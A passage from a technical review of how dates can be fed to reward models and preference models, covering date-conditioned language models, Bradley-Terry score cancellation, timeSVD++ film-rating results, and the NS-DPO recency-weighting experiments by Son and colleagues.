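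The backbone may have a default year even when the input contains no date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used ten prompts to test which year a model gave as the present. The prompts produced different years before the model was fine-tuned on example answers, but afterwards they all produced 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

### Separate models for separate periods

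Several later designs divide the training data by period instead of putting the date in the text. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained six models of 480 million parameters, each on a two-year slice of web text from between 2013 and 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every model trained on later text, so a question about 2018 cannot use the 2019–2020 model. It then combines the predictions of the remaining models, and in some versions a small network sets the weight of each one.

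Faro and colleagues tested this on 10,063 multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options included answers that were correct in other years. The best versions scored about 3% higher than general-purpose models with 3 billion parameters, which is roughly the size of the six models combined, and made up to 15% fewer errors involving the wrong period. Dividing the data lowered the average score on eight general tests to 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all of it. The dates were also imprecise, since they recorded when a crawler collected a page, which could be years after someone wrote it.

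The questions in that test covered 2013 to 2024, the same years as the training data, so they could not test extrapolation. The design also rules it out, because all six models are active for any date after 2024 and the system therefore gives the same answer for 2026 as for 2030. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, using no text from after the cutoff. This is useful for testing financial forecasts on past data without including the outcomes in the training data, but none of the models takes the date as an input.

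In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of the training text. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on web pages from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order and saved a copy after each year. On questions about changing facts, each copy was most accurate for the year just before its data ended, and less accurate for later years. A model trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024 did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on facts from 2024. Fabre and colleagues attribute this to older facts being repeated in every crawl. Preference comparisons are not repeated in this way, but a reward model could show a similar lag if its developer keeps adding new comparisons to a large old collection.

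The only positive result on extrapolation among these designs comes from Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*. They worked on retrievers, programs that find documents relevant to a question. "Preference" in their title means favouring documents from the right period and has nothing to do with people's choices. Starting from an existing retriever, Contriever, they trained one version on Wikipedia from 2018 and another on Wikipedia from 2021. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives a "time vector" $\tau$ for each year. To cover a year in between, they mixed the two vectors:

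$$\theta_{\text{mid}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{2018} + \alpha\,\tau_{2021}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the retriever's weights, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 for 2018 to 1 for 2021. The scores measure how near the top of the list the right documents appeared, with a maximum of 100. On questions that named 2019, the mixture scored 32.9, against 29.7 for the original Contriever. On questions that named 2020, it scored slightly lower than Contriever, 30.6 against 31.3. When the questions left the year out, the mixture scored higher for both years.

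To extrapolate beyond the training data, Kim and colleagues added the difference between a 2022 vector and the 2021 vector to the 2018 vector, giving each part a weight of one half. They tested the result on questions from December 2023. It scored 30.0, compared with 27.8 for their 2022 retriever and 42.5 for one trained on 2023 data. On this single test set, extrapolation closed about 15% of the gap between those two retrievers.

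Even this gain may not come from following a trend. The formula halves the 2018 vector, which brings the weights closer to those of the original Contriever, so the extrapolated retriever could have improved simply by becoming less specialised in an outdated period. In the main experiments, the original Contriever scored 46.0 on December 2023 questions that named the date, almost as high as the 48.2 of a retriever trained on that month, though the two experiments may not be directly comparable. The extrapolation test did not include the original Contriever, and adding it could settle this.

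| Work | How time enters | Tested on dates after the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Dhingra and colleagues | Year written before the text | Yes, 2019 and 2020; no changed fact predicted |
| Zhao and Zhu | Year written before the text, order of records | No, they tested updates with new facts |
| Faro and colleagues | One model for every two years, chosen by date | No |
| *DatedGPT* | One model for each yearly cutoff | Yes, the 2017 model on company headlines up to 2024 |
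| Fabre and colleagues | Order of the training text | Yes, each yearly copy on later years; accuracy fell |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights moved between periods | Yes, December 2023 only; a small gain |

Work on labels other than dates suggests that including them in training helps. *MAPLE* (2026) kept the geographic origin of news articles in the training text and found a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only at test time. It proposes publication dates as a possible extension.

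### From facts to preferences

The averaging problem and its remedy, attaching a date to each example, both apply to reward models almost unchanged. Dates suit comparisons better than they suit news articles. An article from 2017 may describe events from 1990, and only 2.1% of the sentences in CustomNews mentioned the year in which the article appeared. A comparison's collection date, if the developer recorded it correctly, is the date on which the rater expressed the preference.

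However, a date gives much less information about a preference than about a fact. In the example of the two clubs, the year reduces the loss from 0.69 to zero, which removes all the uncertainty about the player's club. In the rice example, it reduces the loss only from 0.69 to 0.64, which removes 8% of the uncertainty about a rater's choice. Reward models also have far less data for learning this weaker signal. Dhingra and colleagues had a million articles a year, whereas Wang and colleagues collected about 40,000 pairs of answers in total. If a date adds only a point or two to scores on facts, its effect on a reward model's accuracy could be too small to detect without a large test set.

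Preferences may still be easier to extrapolate than facts. Facts mostly change one at a time and for unrelated reasons, so Powell's appointment doesn't help predict where Ronaldo will play next. But a growing dislike of hedging might develop over several years and affect answers to thousands of prompts, which would give a reward model many comparisons from which to learn the trend. Language models' failure to predict new officeholders is therefore weak evidence against extrapolating preferences. The experiments on facts also provide little evidence that preferences can be extrapolated, because their gains on later years came mainly from carry-forward.

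Predictions about preferences are also harder to check. A single reliable source can establish who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, but measuring a preference takes many raters, and the result depends on who they are.

The same difficulty arises with uncertainty about the future. A language model that gives each of two clubs a probability of 50% cannot identify the right one. A reward model may give each of two answers 50% because people are evenly divided or because it has no basis for a prediction at that date, and the Bradley-Terry formula produces the same number in both cases. If a date-conditioned model became less certain about later years, as Temporal did, its predictions would move towards 50%, and a developer could mistake that for a forecast that people will disagree.

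## Giving the collection date to a reward model

A date can improve a reward model's predictions only if it changes the gap between the scores of two answers. Suppose a developer builds a model whose score is a fixed part plus an adjustment for the date:

$$r(x, y, t) = r_0(x, y) + g(x, t)$$

The adjustment $g$ may depend on the prompt $x$ and the date $t$, but it is the same for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt on the same date:

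$$r(x, y_1, t) - r(x, y_2, t) = r_0(x, y_1) + g(x, t) - r_0(x, y_2) - g(x, t) = r_0(x, y_1) - r_0(x, y_2)$$

The year adjustment $g$ cancels when the model compares two answers, because it adds the same amount to both scores. For example, suppose two answers have fixed scores of 1.2 and 0.7, and the year adds 0 in 2024, −0.6 in 2025 and 3 in 2026. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.7 in 2024, 0.6 and 0.1 in 2025, and 4.2 and 3.7 in 2026. The gap is always 0.5, so the model predicts for each year that 62% of people prefer the first answer. Every choice of $g$ therefore fits the comparisons equally well.

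Training can therefore teach the model only how the date interacts with the answer, through a term $h(x, y, t)$ that differs between the two answers. Suppose the first answer has two more paragraphs of caveats than the second, and each extra paragraph lowers an answer's score by 0.3 in 2025. The first answer now scores 0.6 and the second 0.7, so the predicted probability that the first is preferred falls to 48%.

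The model can multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the date instead of adding to them. If a new team of raters chooses more carelessly, a factor of 0.5 for their period reduces the gap between two answers' scores from 0.5 to 0.25 and the prediction from 62% to 56%. A positive factor can move predictions towards or away from 50% but never changes which answer is ahead.

The cancellation also makes it easy to build a date-conditioned model that cannot use its date. A developer might turn the date into a vector $e(t)$ and add it to the backbone's final representation of the prompt and answer, $z(x, y)$, just before the linear layer with weights $w$:

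$$r(x, y, t) = w \cdot \big(z(x, y) + e(t)\big) = w \cdot z(x, y) + w \cdot e(t)$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so the model makes the same predictions as one that isn't given the date, however many parameters $e(t)$ has. To affect the predictions, the date has to enter earlier in the network or multiply the representation of the answer.

### Scores from different dates are not comparable

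Only the gaps between answers' scores for the same date, and changes in those gaps from one date to another, have meaning. If a trained model gives an answer a score of 1.2 for 2024 and 0.6 for 2026, the drop doesn't mean people like the answer less, because the developer could add 5 to every 2026 score without changing any predictions.

This does no harm when a developer ranks several answers to one prompt using the same scoring date, but it matters when she applies a fixed cutoff, such as keeping only answers that score above 1.0. A cutoff chosen for 2024 scores might let through almost everything or almost nothing with a 2026 scoring date. A higher average score at a later scoring date is also no evidence that people are more satisfied.

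Absolute labels can put the scores on a common scale. If raters also record whether each answer is acceptable, the developer can train the same score to predict that, with a threshold $c$ that stays fixed over time:

$$P(y \text{ acceptable} \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x, y, t) - c\big)$$

If 70% of raters accept an answer in 2024 and 50% accept it in 2026, its score has to fall by 0.85. The adjustment $g$ then measures how strict raters have become.

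Anchor items, the saved answers that raters judge again in every period, provide a weaker link between scores at different dates. At each date, the developer can subtract the anchor's score from the score of another answer to the same prompt. These differences are comparable across dates only if people's opinion of the anchor has stayed the same, which the developer cannot confirm from comparisons alone.

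### Writing the date in the text

The simplest design puts a string such as "year: 2025" in front of the prompt, as Dhingra and colleagues did for facts:

$$r(x, y, t) = w \cdot z\big(d(t) \oplus x \oplus y\big)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the date as text and $\oplus$ is concatenation. The backbone processes the date together with the answer, so in principle it can learn any interaction between them, such as a growing dislike of caveats in cooking advice but not in medical advice. Including the date adds a few tokens per answer.

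Unlike a model trained on one year, a single model trained with dates can also learn how often things change, as Dhingra and colleagues pointed out. For instance, it can learn that there is a football World Cup every four years.

The drawback is that the model's behavior is unpredictable for years missing from its training comparisons. The backbone was probably trained on ordinary text containing "2027" and may treat it much like 2026, but the reward model had no comparisons from which to learn how that string should affect a score. The problem is worse if the developer instead adds a new vocabulary entry for each year, because the entry for 2027 keeps its random initial values.

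### Turning the date into numbers

A developer can also keep the date out of the text and use it to modify the backbone's internal state. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, did this with elapsed time. They gave a 3-billion-parameter language model tasks such as deciding whether stored data had expired, and supplied the number of seconds since some event through a separate channel. They converted the seconds into 31 numbers: a sine and a cosine at each of 15 timescales, plus a logarithm that keeps growing. Two small linear maps turned these into a scaling $\gamma(t)$ and a shift $\beta(t)$, which changed the internal state $z$ at a given layer:

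$$z' = z + \alpha \odot \big(\gamma(t) \odot z + \beta(t)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication. The gate $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before the change. A developer could add a date to a finished reward model in the same way, without changing its scores at the start of training.

In a reward model, the layer matters. If the developer modifies only the final representation, the shift $\beta(t)$ cancels and the gap becomes

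$$\sum_j w_j \big(1 + \alpha_j \gamma_j(t)\big) \big(z_j(x, y_1) - z_j(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the elements of the representation. The date then changes only how much each element counts. At earlier layers the shift can matter too, because later layers combine it with the content of the answer.

Siavoshian and colleagues measured 93.1% accuracy with the separate channel, compared with 55.1% without the time and 33.2% when they shuffled the times between tasks. A model trained with the timestamp in its prompt did better, reaching 98.9%. The correct answers in these tasks followed fixed rules, so the time helped predict them far more than a date would help predict a preference. The main advantage of the separate channel is that a developer can remove or shuffle the date without altering the text, which makes it easy to check whether the model uses the date.

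A date-conditioned reward model's scores for dates after its training period depend on how the date is encoded. Sines and cosines with a period of one year have the same values in March 2027 as in March 2026, so a model with only those date inputs can learn a seasonal pattern but no trend. A count of years since the start of the data keeps rising, but a neural network's response to counts beyond its training range is determined by its weights, not by evidence about preferences at those dates.

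### Separate parameters for each period

Another option is to share the backbone and give each period its own final layer, or head:

$$r(x, y, t) = w_{k(t)} \cdot z(x, y)$$

where $k(t)$ is the period that contains the date. Heads are cheap. If the representation has 4,096 elements, twelve quarterly heads have about 49,000 weights between them, which is negligible next to a backbone with billions. They can represent a sudden change as easily as a gradual one. A developer who wants the backbone to change as well can train a whole model for each period, as Faro and colleagues did for two-year slices of web text, but then every period costs a full model.

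If a reward model has a separate head for each period, each head learns only from that period's comparisons and so has less data. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, raise this objection to an earlier recommender system that trained one model per period, because ratings are scarce even before they are divided.

There is no head for a date after the last period, so the developer has to choose an existing one, usually the latest, which amounts to carry-forward. Recurring periods are an exception. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a separate matrix for each time period because people's preferences fluctuate periodically. If the periods were days of the week, next Monday could use the matrix from past Mondays.

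### Feature weights that change smoothly

A developer who suspects that particular tastes are changing can model them directly:

$$r(x, y, t) = r_0(x, y) + \sum_k b_k\,(t - t_0)\,f_k(x, y)$$

Each $f_k$ is a measurable feature of the answer, such as its length or its number of caveats. The number $b_k$ is the yearly change in that feature's weight, and $t_0$ is a reference date in the middle of the training data. With ten features, the model has only ten extra parameters, and a developer can read the estimated changes in taste directly from the $b_k$. But the model misses any change in taste that none of the features captures.

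This design does have a defined prediction for every future date, because the line continues. But a straight line is only one of many curves that fit the past. For film ratings, Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used a curve that flattens with distance from the average date $\bar t$ of a person's ratings:

$$\mathrm{dev}(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t - \bar t)\,|t - \bar t|^{0.4}$$

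A straight line and Koren's curve both fit the rice example's shares of 70%, 50% and 30% exactly, as does a separate value for each year. They disagree about later years:

| Rule for later dates | Share preferring the long answer, 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2025 value | 30% | 30% |
| Koren's curve | 25% | 15% |
| Straight line | 16% | Under 1% |

Nothing in the training data can decide between these rules.

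A smooth function need not produce a trend either. Koren also tried a spline, which estimates values at several control dates and averages them with weights $e^{-\gamma|t - t_l|}$, where $t_l$ is a control date and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. As time passes after the last control date, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the spline's prediction stays constant.

### Asking a judge model about a date

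A developer without dated comparisons could use a general-purpose language model as the judge. The prompt would contain the question, both answers and an instruction such as "Choose the answer that most users would have preferred in March 2025." This needs no training, but each judgment requires a call to a large model. The judge could draw on anything in its training text about how tastes have changed, including complaints about chatbots.

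The judge avoids the problem of a common adjustment if it chooses between two answers directly. If it grades each answer out of ten, its grades for different dates are comparable only if it uses the same scale for every date. It will give a verdict for any date, including dates after its training data end, but such a verdict is a guess based on text, and checking it requires dated human comparisons.

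| Design | Interactions it can learn | Extra cost | At a date outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the text | Any, in principle | A few tokens | Unpredictable until tested |
| Date as numbers | Any, if added early enough | Small added layers | Repeats for periodic inputs, otherwise unpredictable |
| Head or model per period | Any reweighting of shared features, or anything with full models | A small layer or a whole model per period | Undefined until the developer picks a period |
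| Smooth feature weights | Only changes in the chosen features | A few parameters per feature | Follows the chosen curve, which may be wrong |
| Prompted judge | Whatever it learned from text | A model call per judgment | A guess |

Neither separate heads nor new vocabulary entries have a defined value for future years. If the training data end in 2026, the parameters for 2027 don't affect the score of any answer in the data, so the training loss is the same whatever their values are.

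### What film recommendations show

Recommender systems provide the longest record of adding dates to models of preference. Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings, from one to five stars, for a contest to improve its film recommendations. Koren's model for these data, timeSVD++, predicts the rating that user $u$ gives film $i$ on day $t$. Leaving out a term for which films the user has rated, the formula is

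$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i \cdot p_u(t)$$

The average of all ratings is $\mu$. The user's generosity is $b_u(t)$ and the film's popularity is $b_i(t)$. The last term matches the film's characteristics $q_i$ with the user's tastes $p_u(t)$. Koren divided the six years into 30 bins of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate popularity adjustment in each bin. Generosity and taste each had a constant part, a part that followed the flattening curve, and a separate adjustment for each day.

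Adding the dates to the largest version of the model reduced the root mean squared error from 0.8911 to 0.8799 stars and roughly doubled the training time. That is a substantial gain by the contest's standards. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) notes that the best error in the contest took a year to fall from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

Much of this gain would probably disappear if people compared films instead of rating them, because a user's generosity on a given day affects both films equally and cancels. In Koren's models without the taste term, the error was 0.9799 with no dates, 0.9771 when film popularity could change over time, and 0.9605 when user generosity could change as well. About 86% of that improvement came from user generosity, which would cancel in a comparison. A jump in early 2004, when the average rating rose from about 3.4 to over 3.6 stars, would probably also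 cancel. One of Koren's explanations is that Netflix had changed the labels on its stars, which would have raised the ratings of most films together.

Zafari and colleagues tested the parts separately. Their model, Aspect-MF, uses Koren's bins and curve, and lets a developer switch drift on or off for general biases, for preferences between features (genre over language, say) and for preferences within a feature (drama over comedy). They compared seven combinations with their own earlier model, which didn't use dates, on three datasets and two measures of error. The four combinations with drifting biases were significantly better than the earlier model in all 24 tests that covered all users. The three in which only preferences drifted were significantly better in one of 18 tests.

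Their biases cover both film popularity and user generosity, so some of the benefit could remain in comparisons. But the result is discouraging for reward models, which would depend on the changes in taste. Using dates could also increase error when data were scarce. For users with fewer than five ratings on one of the sites, all four combinations with drifting biases had a significantly higher average error than the model without dates.

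### Whether the film models worked on later ratings

Koren tested each user on ratings made after that user's training ratings. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* therefore calls the contest a forecasting problem, while Wu, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Recommender Networks*, call it mostly interpolation. Both descriptions are fair. Each user's test ratings came later, but other users' training ratings covered the same months, so the training data already reflected how popular a film was at the time.

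The model in Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* improves its predictions by separating temporary effects from lasting taste, without trying to predict how tastes will change. If a user gives unusually high ratings on one day, the model attributes them to that day and gets a cleaner estimate of the user's lasting taste. A later version of the paper explains that the adjustment for a single day is zero on future days. A reward model could benefit in the same way, even without forecasting a trend, if, for example, one batch of comparisons came from a careless team.

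Two groups later tested timeSVD++ on ratings that all came after the training data. The table compares its errors with those of probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF), a standard model that doesn't use dates. Lower is better, and the datasets use different rating scales.

| Test | PMF, no dates | timeSVD++ |
|---|---|---|
| Wu: Netflix, six months of training, tested on December 2005 | 0.9584 | 0.9589 |
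| Wu: Netflix, six years of training, tested on December 2005 | 0.9252 | 0.9275 |
| Wu: IMDb, trained to 2012, tested on January to September 2013 | 2.3913 | 2.0037 |
| Song: film ratings from Twitter | 1.5723 | 1.4630 |
| Song: MovieLens | 0.8202 | 0.7985 |
| Song: Netflix | 0.9421 | 0.9311 |

Wu and colleagues found no benefit on Netflix and a large one on IMDb. But U-AutoRec, a neural network that doesn't use dates, scored 2.0290 on IMDb, so most of the gap there is due to PMF's weakness on those data. For the last three rows, taken from *Coupled Variational Recurrent Collaborative Filtering* (2019), Song, Chang and Hu retrained both models from scratch at every step on all the ratings so far and then predicted only the next few weeks. None of these tests isolates the effect of the dates, because timeSVD++ also uses which films a person chose to rate, and PMF does not.

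*Local Popularity and Time in top-N Recommendation* (2018) tested models on ranking items that users would rate later, which is closer to what a reward model does. TimeSVD++ did badly, but so did the other factorisation models in the test, and Koren had designed TimeSVD++ to predict ratings.

Zafari and colleagues trained on 80% of the ratings and tested on the other 20%, but did not state that the test ratings were later than the training ratings. A random split can exaggerate a model's advantage. *Modeling Dynamic User Preference via Dictionary Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that two models clearly beat an older one on randomly chosen Netflix ratings but only matched it on later ones. The film models therefore show that dates help explain past ratings, but are only weak evidence that dates help predict later ones.

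### How finely to divide time

Short periods can track quick changes but contain less data. For film ratings, the length of the period made little difference over a wide range. Koren found about the same accuracy with many bin sizes. In the Wu group's model, which updates its estimates of each user and film as ratings arrive, steps of one day and seven days gave errors between 0.9427 and 0.9459. *Dynamic Matrix Recovery* (2023) divided seven years of Netflix ratings into between 1 and 1,000 intervals. Accuracy was lower with fewer than 50 intervals, an average of nearly two months each, and using more than 50 only increased computing time.

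Developers of reward models have less data for each period. Suppose a developer has 40,000 comparisons from two years, and in one out of 20 the answers differ mainly in how much they hedge. That leaves about 83 such comparisons a month, so the measured share preferring the hedged answer has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. The standard error falls to 3.2 points with quarterly periods and 1.6 with yearly ones. A change of four points a year would be too small to detect from month to month, so quarters are a sensible starting point for a dataset of this size. Using the date as a number in a smooth function avoids having to choose a period length, but requires the developer to choose a curve.

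### Missing dates

Some comparisons will have no date, and some users of the model will not supply one. A developer can handle both cases by adding an "unknown" value and replacing a random share of the known dates with it during training. The model then learns to predict preferences with and without a date. Comparing the two predictions for a pair of answers also shows how much the date affects the model's preference between them.

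Without a date, the model returns the same average of past preferences as a date-blind model (50% in the rice example). To get current preferences, the user has to supply a current date.

"Unknown" can also end up standing for a particular period if most undated examples come from it. Suppose all 100 comparisons from 2023 are undated, and the developer hides 10% of the dates from 2024 and 2025. The undated examples are then 100 comparisons from 2023 and 10 from each later year, and 65% of them favour the long answer. If she hides half the later dates instead, the figure is 55%, closer to the true average of 50%. When missing dates are concentrated in old data, the developer should hide more of the recent dates, or give the old comparisons approximate dates if she knows roughly when they were made.

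### Linking neighbouring periods

With separate parameters for each period, a developer can reduce noise by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty also determines what happens at dates without data. Let $v_t$ be the parameter for period $t$, such as the score gap between the two rice answers in that year. Three common penalties are

$$\lambda \sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \lambda \sum_t (v_{t+1} - v_t)^2, \qquad \lambda \sum_t (v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1})^2$$

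where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\bar v$ is a value shared by all periods.

Only the penalty affects a parameter for 2026, a year without any comparisons, so training sets it to whatever makes the penalty smallest. Penalising distance from the shared value sets the 2026 gap to the past average of zero, which gives a prediction of 50%. Penalising differences between neighbouring years sets it to the 2025 gap of −0.85, which gives 30%. Penalising changes in the yearly step repeats the last step, so the gap becomes −1.69 and the prediction 16%. These are the predictions from averaging over the past, carry-forward and extrapolation, respectively. Koren's zero default for future days works like the first penalty, since it returns a user to their long-term average.

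These figures assume a weak penalty, which leaves the gaps for the training years almost unchanged. A strong penalty on differences between neighbouring years makes them more alike and can hide a real change. A fixed penalty also treats batches collected a month apart like batches collected a year apart. Song and colleagues avoided this by letting the expected size of a change in a user's tastes depend on the time since that user's previous ratings. A developer who collects comparisons in irregular batches can similarly divide each squared difference by the time between the two batches.

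## Training on dated comparisons: dates in the prompt or less weight on old labels

Son and colleagues (ICML 2025) ran the closest direct test of putting a date in the prompt. They trained a language model on comparisons whose labels changed over 100 time steps, and tried two ways of using the time step. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) gives older comparisons less weight in training, while tDPO adds the time step to the prompt. NS-DPO helped considerably when many labels had changed, but tDPO did hardly better than ignoring time. However, the simulated preferences had stopped changing well before the test date, so neither method had to predict a change.

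### A model from sports ranking

NS-DPO is based on the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use in sport because a team's strength changes during a season. If team $i$ has strength $a_i(t)$ on day $t$, it beats team $j$ with probability $\sigma(a_i(t) - a_j(t))$. In *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013) made each team's strength depend on an exponentially weighted moving average of its past results, so a result counts for less with every later game. They estimated separate strengths for home and away games, and applied the model to a season of NBA basketball and one of Italian football, where games can end in a draw.

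A basketball team plays dozens of games in a season, and each game gives new evidence of its strength. People usually judge a given pair of AI answers once, or a few times within days, so a reward model cannot track each answer's strength over time. Instead, it has to learn how people's opinions of features that many answers share, such as caveats or bold text, have changed.

### How the weighting works

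NS-DPO estimates scores for a single date, the present. Son and colleagues use $T$ for the present step, which comes one step after the last training comparison, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+, T) - r(x_i, y_i^-, T)\big)$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the chosen answer in comparison $i$, $y_i^-$ is the rejected one and $t_i$ is the step at which someone compared them. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Both scores are for date $T$, so the comparison's date affects only its weight. An older comparison counts as weaker evidence about present preferences. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the weights become equal and the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

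A developer could use this loss to train a separate reward model. Son and colleagues used it with DPO, where the score is

$$r(x, y, T) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that is the same for both answers}$$

and $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the assistant before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. Their results are therefore about scores derived from an assistant's own probabilities. Keswani and colleagues point out that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model both assume stable preferences, so the weighting addresses a problem that the two methods share. It need not work equally well for both.

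Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 for two of their three language-model datasets. The newest comparison then has a weight of 1, and the weight halves about every 13.5 steps back in time. A comparison 50 steps older has a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. Over 100 steps, the last 33 carry 82% of the total weight and the first 33 carry less than 3%.

Unequal weights also make the estimates noisier, as if there were fewer comparisons. A standard measure of the effective number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the 100 steps are worth about 39 equally weighted ones.

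In the rice example, with a step of one year and $\gamma = 0.5$, the votes from 2023, 2024 and 2025 have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The predicted share preferring the long answer is 41%, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ it is 32%. Lowering $\gamma$ moves the prediction from the pooled 50% towards the 2025 figure of 30%, but never below it, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged. Recency weighting therefore cannot extrapolate, and is a compromise between averaging over the past and carry-forward.

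A sliding window is a simpler alternative. The developer drops every comparison older than a chosen number of steps and weights the rest equally. Son and colleagues call the DPO version SW-DPO.

### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly NS-DPO can do. Their measure is regret, the difference in expected reward at step $T$ between the best possible assistant and the trained one. The proof covers a simple kind of model whose scores are weighted sums of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the regret satisfies

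$$R_T = \tilde O\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $B_T$ is an upper limit on total drift. To measure the drift, one takes the distance that the true feature weights move at each step and adds up these distances.

The bound is proportional to the number of features and to the square root of total drift. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for stationary preferences need only four times as many to halve their bound, because it is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$.

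The proof requires a known limit on total drift and a minimum number of comparisons in every period. The answers must also vary in all the features, and both the features and their weights must be bounded. Preferences can change in any way within the drift limit, including in a single large jump.

The theorem also gives a value for the discount, $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $B_T$ is the total distance the true weights move, $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of steps. More drift lowers $\gamma$, and no drift gives $\gamma = 1$, which is ordinary DPO. The small simulation described below has $d = 8$, $T = 101$ and $B_T \approx 3.14$, so $\gamma \approx 0.94$. A developer with real comparisons would have to guess $B_T$.

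The guarantee is weak when preferences keep drifting. If a developer collects comparisons for twice as long while preferences drift at the same rate, $n$ and $B_T$ both double and the bound gets about 19% worse. The bound also applies only to step $T$, immediately after the data end, so it does not cover an assistant still in use a year later.

### The simulated drift

In the small simulation, which had no language model, Son and colleagues used eight feature weights to generate 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The weights were constant for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. On comparisons from step 101, NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. SW-DPO was about as accurate with a window of 33 steps, which contained only comparisons made after the drift had ended. Longer windows included older, conflicting labels,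 which reduced accuracy, while a window of 10 steps left so little data that training slowed.

For the main experiments, they used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Besides NS-DPO, they trained models with tDPO, ordinary DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that also ignores time. They created three datasets:

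- *Opinions.* The prompts were survey questions about global issues, and the labels came from the answers people gave in different countries. If 60% of a country's respondents chose one option and 20% another, the first option would win 75% of comparisons between the two. The labels followed US opinion for the first third of the steps and shifted gradually in the middle third. In the last third they followed German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The researchers kept 10,000 comparisons, all involving answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, and tested on new questions.
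- *UltraFeedback.* One public reward model, PairRM, supplied the early labels for general prompts, and another, ArmoRM, supplied the later ones. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers also varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. There were 10,000 training comparisons and 500 test comparisons.
- *Helpful and harmless.* Here the prompts included dubious requests, such as how best to rob a store. Early labels favoured the more helpful answer and later ones the safer answer, according to two separate scores from ArmoRM. In one version the labels switched suddenly. In the other, they were based on helpfulness for the first third, moved gradually towards safety in the middle third and were based on safety for the last third. (The printed formula for the middle third appears to have the two weights the wrong way round.) There were 15,000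 training comparisons and 2,000 test comparisons.

### The results

On the opinion data, NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate at step 101, compared with about 55% for DPO and IPO. Adding the time step to the prompt did not meaningfully improve on DPO.

On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO's advantage was largest when the labels changed late and most comparisons were affected. The weights explain why:

| Step at which the labels changed | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of total weight, with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
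|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the most extreme version, every label was reversed at the switch. When the switch came at step 81, most of the training labels were wrong by the test date, and DPO and IPO tended to learn the old preferences. NS-DPO gave most of the weight to the new labels in all three cases, and its accuracy stayed above 50%. Across the UltraFeedback and sudden-change helpful-harmless tests, the gap between NS-DPO and the methods that ignore time reached 20 points.

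NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when the labels changed on 70% or fewer of the UltraFeedback comparisons, and also when nothing changed. In that last test, NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ effectively had only 39% as much data as DPO, so the 10,000 comparisons were apparently more than the task needed. A developer with 1,000 comparisons might well lose accuracy by using NS-DPO.

On the helpful-harmless data with gradual change, NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than DPO. For the sudden changes, Son and colleagues chose $\gamma$ using the step at which they had switched the labels:

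$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\text{cp}}}$$

where $t_{\text{cp}}$ is that step. For a change at step 81, this gives 0.76, and every comparison from before the change has less than 1% of the newest one's weight. A developer would not know when preferences had changed, or whether they had, so this part of the test was easier than real use. The tests with a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.95 are better evidence.

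### What the experiments could not show

In every dataset, the labels had stopped changing before the training data ended. The right prediction for step 101 was the same as for step 100, so methods could carry the latest preferences forward without needing to extrapolate.

A model that extrapolated could have scored worse. Suppose 40% of people prefer an answer during the first third of the steps, and the share rises evenly to 70% in the middle third, then stays there. A straight line fitted to all 100 steps predicts about 77% for step 101, when the true share is still 70%. Testing extrapolation would require a simulation in which preferences keep changing after the training data ends.

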